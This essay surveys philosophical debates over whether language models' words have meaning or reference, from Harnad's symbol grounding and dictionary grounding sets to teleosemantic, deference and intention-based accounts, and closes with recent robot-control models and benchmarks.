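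Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" and "heavy" changes as they adapt to the thin air and low gravity, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model is a map of Earth, connected to nothing on Mars. But the advice is terrible because "outside" still means outside. A settler who had learned about Mars only from bad books might say the same thing, and we would call it false rather than meaningless.

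Requiring direct coupling would also rule out much of what people think about, including uranium and Napoleon. Cojocariu can answer that people have direct contact with many other things and build on that, whereas a text-only model has no such contact to build on. This reply is close to Harnad's view that some words need grounding in perception before descriptions can ground the rest. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject that view, arguing that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

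*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the related criticism that teleosemantics explains what the states of an organised system represent but not how such a system comes about. This criticism matters less for language models, because we know how training produces them and Othello-GPT shows that one part of a network can come to use what another part records.

Many current AI systems combine a language model with memory, search and other tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière are unsure whether the content in such a system belongs to the model, a planning module, or the whole arrangement over time. They suggest that different parts might acquire content through different histories. They also think that a model's content may be partly or wholly "alien", because training might select states because they track features of the world that human concepts do not pick out.

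The possibility of alien content complicates their view that a model's words get meaning from its internal states. If the state behind "dog" tracks something other than dogs, the model's word "dog" may not mean dog, even though everyone reads it that way.

### Libraries and newly coined names

A language model's words may get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a photocopier, the copy is about Shakespeare even though nobody intended to make it, whereas the same sentence formed by chance in sand is not about him. Lederman and Mahowald say that the copy has *derivative* meaning, because a causal chain connects it to somebody who was writing about Shakespeare. They ask whether language models are like libraries and photocopiers, which pass on what people meant without having beliefs or intentions.

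One difficulty is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with others from its data, turning a true sentence about when Shakespeare was born into a false one about Plato. The new sentence is meaningful because the name has a history and the program preserves the structure around it. If a program that picked words at random produced the same sentence, it would be a fluke, like the writing in the sand. Language models are more like the name-swapping program, because they turn intelligible training text into intelligible output and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

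Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that models are not really sensitive to intelligibility, because training would have produced the same weights if people had always used English sentences with completely different meanings. That seems right, but a photocopier would also have produced the same marks in that case, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies mean what the originals mean. A better reason to doubt that a model's new sentence means anything is that nobody ever meant anything by it, whereas a photocopied text has an author.

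Lederman and Mahowald give a case that is harder to explain on the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet and took part in the Committee of Public Safety. Starlight seems to be Robespierre. Nobody had used that name for him before, so it could not have inherited its reference from the training data.

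Human intentions might enter at some other point, but Lederman and Mahowald doubt that they explain the case. For instance, the user might intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but a randomly generated prompt could have produced the same story. It would be simpler to say that GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system can have beliefs and intentions even without being conscious, so long as attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald think that, on this view, the new name is some evidence that models have intentions. They also have some sympathy for the alternative that a model's ordinary words have meaning but its invented names do not refer.

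Stone and Stojnić answer that a new name does not need an intention. They consider a friend who plays the same game with Paul Barras in mind, but misremembers history and describes Robespierre. They judge that the story is still about Robespierre. This is doubtful, because if the friend then revealed that the answer was Barras, many people would say that the clues about Barras had been wrong.

But a defender of the library view can give a simpler reply. The words in the description have inherited meanings and together fit Robespierre, so the new name can get its reference from them, much as "zebra" gets its meaning from "horse" and "stripes" in Harnad's example. This works only when the description fits one person, but that seems to be true of the cases that make us think the name refers.

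### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that any of a model's words have meaning. In their main argument, a speaker named Sita sees something in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, and something has to connect the speaker to the conventions of one language rather than another.

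Sita need not be aware of any such intention. It is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models do not meet even this condition. The pieces of text they process often do not correspond to units of meaning, "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment, and training teaches a model only which pieces are likely to come next. When a chatbot writes that a bat is a flying mammal, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. This pretence gives the sentence an "ersatz meaning", from which readers can still learn something true.

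One response is that models can defer to the people whose words they learned. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you also got the name from other people, but you are not using it to refer to the emperor. Lucy's case is different, they argue, because she intends to use the name as others do, so deference itself requires an intention.

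Stone and Stojnić offer the strongest reply. Suppose you mean to say that cats belong to the cat family, but a slip of the tongue makes you say "rats" instead. You have said something false, because "rats" kept its usual meaning even though you did not intend to use the word. On their view, which word you produce depends on which item your language system selected, and its meaning depends on that item's history, going back to when somebody coined it. The aardvark's name is a new word that happens to sound like the emperor's. Just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules, a language model produces words with their usual meanings because it selects items that it acquired from people's use of them.

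Stone and Stojnić also respond to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about "bat". The claim is true only of the first step of processing, when a model has the same vector for both meanings. Attention then changes the vector to fit the context. During training, the vector for "racket" moves in one direction when words such as "tennis" are nearby and in another when the nearby words are about noise. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models distinguish fine shades of word meaning in this way.

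The argument from slips is less conclusive. Someone who says "rats" by mistake still intends to speak English, so the example shows only that a word can have meaning without an intention to use that particular word. It does not show that a system with no intentions can produce meaningful words.

However, the two positions are closer than they seem. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention is an internal representation that explains what the speaker says. A language model has internal states that distinguish animal bats from sports bats and affect what it writes. Whether these states count as concepts of bats depends on whether they are about bats, which Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions are meant to determine. So the lack of intentions is not an independent argument against Coelho Mollo and Millière. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would first have to show that the states represent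 nothing outside the text.

Stone and Stojnić avoid that question by asking only whether a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, not whether the chatbot means anything by them. Their answer explains how "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can be true when a chatbot writes it. But Harnad was asking for more than sentences that can be true or false, since even a railway timetable has those.

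## Direct contact with things: dictionaries, ChatGPT and robots

Harnad's *Language writ large* (2025) is a dialogue with GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. He compares ChatGPT to a dictionary, whose words mean something to the people who write and read it but nothing to the dictionary itself. He holds that ChatGPT doesn't understand anything, but also that nobody knows how it can do so much.

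### Direct and indirect grounding

The word "apple" is *directly grounded* for you if you can recognise apples and do the right things with them, such as eating them. People learn this largely by trial and error, like the creature in Harnad's mushroom world. But Harnad points out that somebody who already knows which mushrooms are edible could instead tell you, for example, that they have flat, grey caps.

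Harnad calls this *indirect grounding*, and it works only if the listener already knows what "flat", "grey" and "cap" refer to. The listener may have learned those words from other descriptions, but grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down", so the listener must have learned some words without relying on other words.

A description can teach you something even if its source has no grounding. You can learn from a textbook which mushrooms to eat, although the textbook can't recognise a mushroom, and you can learn the same from ChatGPT. On Harnad's view, ChatGPT gives its users indirect grounding but has none itself, because it has no directly grounded words for a description to build on.

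### How many words need direct grounding

Harnad and his colleagues have calculated how many words you would need to know before you could learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) treats a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. The network leaves out word order, grammatical words such as "if", and all but the most common meaning of each word.

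Here is a dictionary of seven words, with the words that define each one in brackets:

- zebra (striped, horse)
- horse (big, animal)
- striped (small)
- big (small)
- small (big)
- animal (alive)
- alive (animal)

Suppose you know only "big" and "animal". You can learn "small" from its definition, which contains only "big", and then "striped". You can also learn "alive" and "horse", and finally "zebra". You need to start with at least two words because "big" and "small" define each other, as do "animal" and "alive". If you know neither word in a pair, you can't learn either from the dictionary. Any one word from each pair will do, so there are four smallest sets.

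The same reasoning applies to a dictionary of any size. A *grounding set* is a set of words from which you can learn all the others, by repeatedly looking up a word whose definition contains only words you know. A set is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every loop of definitions. If it misses a loop, you can't learn any word in that loop, because each definition uses another word in the loop that you don't know. Otherwise, there is always an unknown word whose definition contains only words you know, until you have learned them all.

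Finding the smallest grounding set of a large dictionary is very hard for a computer, so Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues first shrank the dictionaries. They removed every word that appeared in no definition, then every word that appeared only in the definitions of the removed words, and so on. In the small dictionary, this removes "zebra", then "horse" and "striped". They call what remains the *kernel*.

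| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The last two grounding sets are the smallest found in several days of computing, so slightly smaller ones may exist. Harnad usually gives the round figure of 1,000 words. The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries meant to define everything with about 2,000 simple words. They didn't keep to this, but the true minimum turned out to be much lower.

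The study shows that someone who already knows a few hundred words can learn nearly all the others from definitions, but that definitions alone can't teach every word. A dictionary that defines all its words must contain loops, in which words are defined, directly or indirectly, in terms of each other.

It is much less informative about learning. The method counts a word as learnable once you know the words in its definition, even if the definition is useless. Knowing the word "small", for example, would not help you recognise a stripe. The smallest sets are also not lists of things you can point to. At least half of their words come from a central part of the kernel, where words are on average no more concrete than in the rest of the dictionary. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think people can learn even "glee" from examples, by seeing who is gleeful and who is not. But they think that almost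 certainly no one learns one such set through the senses and every other word from definitions. Harnad adds that children, like animals, learn to sort many kinds of things before they have names for them.

For language models, the study's most important limitation is that it covers only definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues distinguish being told what a word refers to from working it out from how people use it, and they leave aside the second, which is how language models mostly learn. So the loops show that some word meanings must come from outside the dictionary, but they don't show that those meanings must come from the senses. For that further claim, Harnad relies on his more general argument that text of any kind connects words only to other words.

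### Why ChatGPT does so well without it

If ChatGPT's words have no grounding, something else must explain why it makes so much sense. Harnad suggests that the explanation lies partly in language itself. He lists six "benign biases", which become strong enough to matter only in an enormous body of text:

- Indirect grounding depends on direct grounding, which the people who wrote the text already had.
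- Definitions are circular, so a small set of words can generate the rest.
- Producing language and understanding it mirror each other.
- A very large collection of sentences may resemble what it describes.
- Neural networks sharpen the boundaries between categories as they learn them.
- There may be laws of thought that limit what people can say.

The idea about resemblance is the most promising. Harnad wonders whether the overall pattern of what people do and don't say resembles the world, even though a single sentence like "The cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat. A language model could detect such a resemblance, but a person couldn't, because nobody could read that much text. Harnad offers no measurements, but the experiments that matched captions to photos fit the idea, since they worked by comparing the pattern of similarities among texts with the pattern among pictures.

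The suggestion about categories starts from colour. Two greens look more alike than a green and a blue, even when the wavelengths in each pair are equally far apart. Learning can have a similar effect. After people learn to tell cancerous cells from healthy ones, cells of the same kind look slightly more alike to them, and cells of different kinds slightly less. Neural networks that learn to sort things change internally in the same way, although they perceive nothing. Harnad asks whether this also happens when a model learns categories from verbal descriptions, and whether it partly makes up for its lack of senses.

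The idea of laws of thought comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that some rules of grammar are common to all languages and that children never hear anyone break them. One explanation he has considered is that a sentence that broke these rules would express something nobody can think. If so, human writing already leaves out unthinkable sentences, and a model that imitates it will seem to think sensibly. But a model that learns from human writing would avoid sentences nobody writes whether or not they are unthinkable, so its good grammar is not evidence for Chomsky's conjecture.

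Harnad calls these suggestions hunches. He thinks that even if they are all correct, they only constrain what a model writes and do not connect any of its words to the world.

### Two Turing tests, and what understanding feels like

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether people could tell its written conversation from a person's. Harnad adds a robotic version, in which the machine must also be indistinguishable from a person in what it does with the things around it. To pass either test, he says, a machine must be able to do everything that people ordinarily can, for a lifetime, and not just fool ten judges for twenty minutes.

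He thinks that only the robotic version escapes Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle could carry out a text-only program himself, but he could not see and grasp as the robot does just by following a program, because these are physical processes. Escaping the argument doesn't show that the robot would understand anything.

Harnad also distinguishes the ability to use words from the feeling of understanding them. He says ChatGPT has the ability "to an astounding extent" but lacks the feeling. Grounding would not explain the feeling. Even if we built a robot that could do everything people do, we would not know how or why it felt anything, or why it would need to. On his view, a robot's words could be connected to things without our knowing whether it understood them in the full human sense.

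After the talk at Mila, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Harnad that language models do have understanding, but of "another kind". Harnad sees no evidence that there is more than one kind. They disagree partly about the word "understanding", since both accept that the models can do a great deal. But Bengio also predicted that the methods behind language models could be extended to the senses and eventually to movement.

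### Whether a model needs senses

Blind people know a lot about colour from what sighted people tell them. In *Vector Grounding?*, a correspondent suggests to Harnad that language models are likewise grounded indirectly, through other people's experience. Harnad replies that blind people ground what they hear in their *own* experience. They can follow a description of something they have never seen because they have learned enough other words by touching, hearing and moving. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, could still feel, smell and handle things, which was enough for her to learn language and then learn the rest through words.

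This is a good answer to the comparison, but Keller could not pick out red things, and she still referred to the colour when she wrote "red". So a person can refer to something without being able to recognise it, as long as they have contact with other things. Her case doesn't show whether someone with no contact with anything could refer at all. No other human case can show this either, because everyone who has learned a language could sense something.

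Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state carry information about a thing and that training selected it for doing so. Neither condition mentions senses, and they conclude that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, learned to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, which by itself only ties one representation to another. A body may not help either. In Google's SayCan, a language model helped choose among skills a robot already had, and separate software carried them out. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a language model does not gain new powers of reference "merely because another subsystem moves through the world".

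Harnad answered in *Vector Grounding?* that they had missed the difference between direct and indirect grounding. He had only skimmed their paper, but he thought they were discussing something different from what he had meant. For him, the causal relation that matters is the ability to recognise and handle the things words refer to, and no text-only model has that ability.

Harnad is right that he and Coelho Mollo and Millière mean different things by "grounding". If a robot formed by chance, like Swampman, but could do everything you can, including finding, naming and peeling apples, it would pass Harnad's tests, which measure only what a system can do. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, its states would not yet be about apples. Conversely, a text-only model that developers have trained to tell the truth about apples could satisfy their account but not Harnad's.

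Both accounts favour a machine that learns to handle apples by handling them. Such a machine also avoids a problem with human raters, who can reward an answer only for matching what they believe. If a robot grips an apple badly, the apple falls whatever anyone believes, although somebody still has to decide that dropping it counts as a failure.

### Systems that see and act

Coelho Mollo and Millière now distinguish a language model attached to a robot from a *vision-language-action model*, which developers train on images, language, and a robot's joint positions and movements all at once. They think this training can select internal states because those states help the robot produce the right result.

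Google DeepMind released a model for controlling robots in November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable so far. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported some of the results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, compared with 0% for an earlier model, and moved a hanging cup to a table in 75%, compared with 29%. It swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% of attempts, which the earlier model never managed.

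In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts. One model kept track of the overall job, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands.

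General-purpose models can also control robots without this kind of training. In Huh, Gu and colleagues' *HomeBody* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Astra directed a real humanoid robot in a kitchen it had not seen before. It cleared away coffee bags, threw out cartons and fetched medicine whose location was shown in its stored images of the room. To do this, it called ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The arrangement resembles SayCan, except that the model received camera images and reports of what had succeeded or failed.

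Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that gave models more direct control, but of a simulated robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes playing melodies on a toy piano or adding numbers on an abacus. But all the models together put only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

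So a model may have a lot of information about dishes and still be unable to handle one. In another simulated test, RoboColiseum, general-purpose models beat a specialised robot model at following instructions and judging space, but lost to it at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes a model that correctly identified a cooking pot but held it awkwardly. When the testers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

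Harnad requires a system to recognise and handle things in the real world. Gemini Robotics 2.5 does this with cups and brackets, and GPT Astra did it in the kitchen with the help of skills that other software supplied. The simulated humanoid does not, because a simulated dish is a set of numbers that people interpret as a dish. Harnad also expects a system to learn from the consequences of its actions. The models in the simulation did so only by writing notes and code, because practice did not change their weights. None of these systems comes close to the full range of human abilities, which his robotic Turing test requires.

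In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad writes that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if it could reach roughly that range. He is less hopeful in *Language writ large*, where he argues that grounding has to go from the bottom up, so adding cameras and arms to a language model would produce at best a "toy" version of grounding.

But his argument that descriptions depend on grounded words doesn't require anyone to learn the grounded words first. Someone who memorises the seven-word dictionary as meaningless sounds, and only later learns to recognise big things and animals, can work out the other five words just as well as someone who learned in the opposite order. If grounding is an ability, it should not matter whether a system read about apples before or after it learned to pick them up.

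Harnad says such hybrids puzzle him. If a robot's language model already associates "cat" with "small felid" and the part that sees and acts does not, he asks which part is teaching the other. The cooking pot example suggests one possible answer. The model could already connect the word "handles" to part of what it saw, so a sentence could improve what its hands did. Indirect grounding is supposed to work this way, although the pot was only simulated.

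Harnad's demand for human scale is also stronger than he needs. He makes it because there are many ways to build a machine with one narrow ability, and we learn nothing about how people think from most of them. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree, and assumes that language models with added senses have a shallow form of it. It makes more sense to treat reference as a matter of degree too, rather than set a single threshold. Harnad himself says that direct grounding proceeds category by category, and Keller learned language without many abilities most people have. A robot that reliably finds the right bracket when someone asks for it has connected the word "bracket" to brackets, even if it can't do the laundry.
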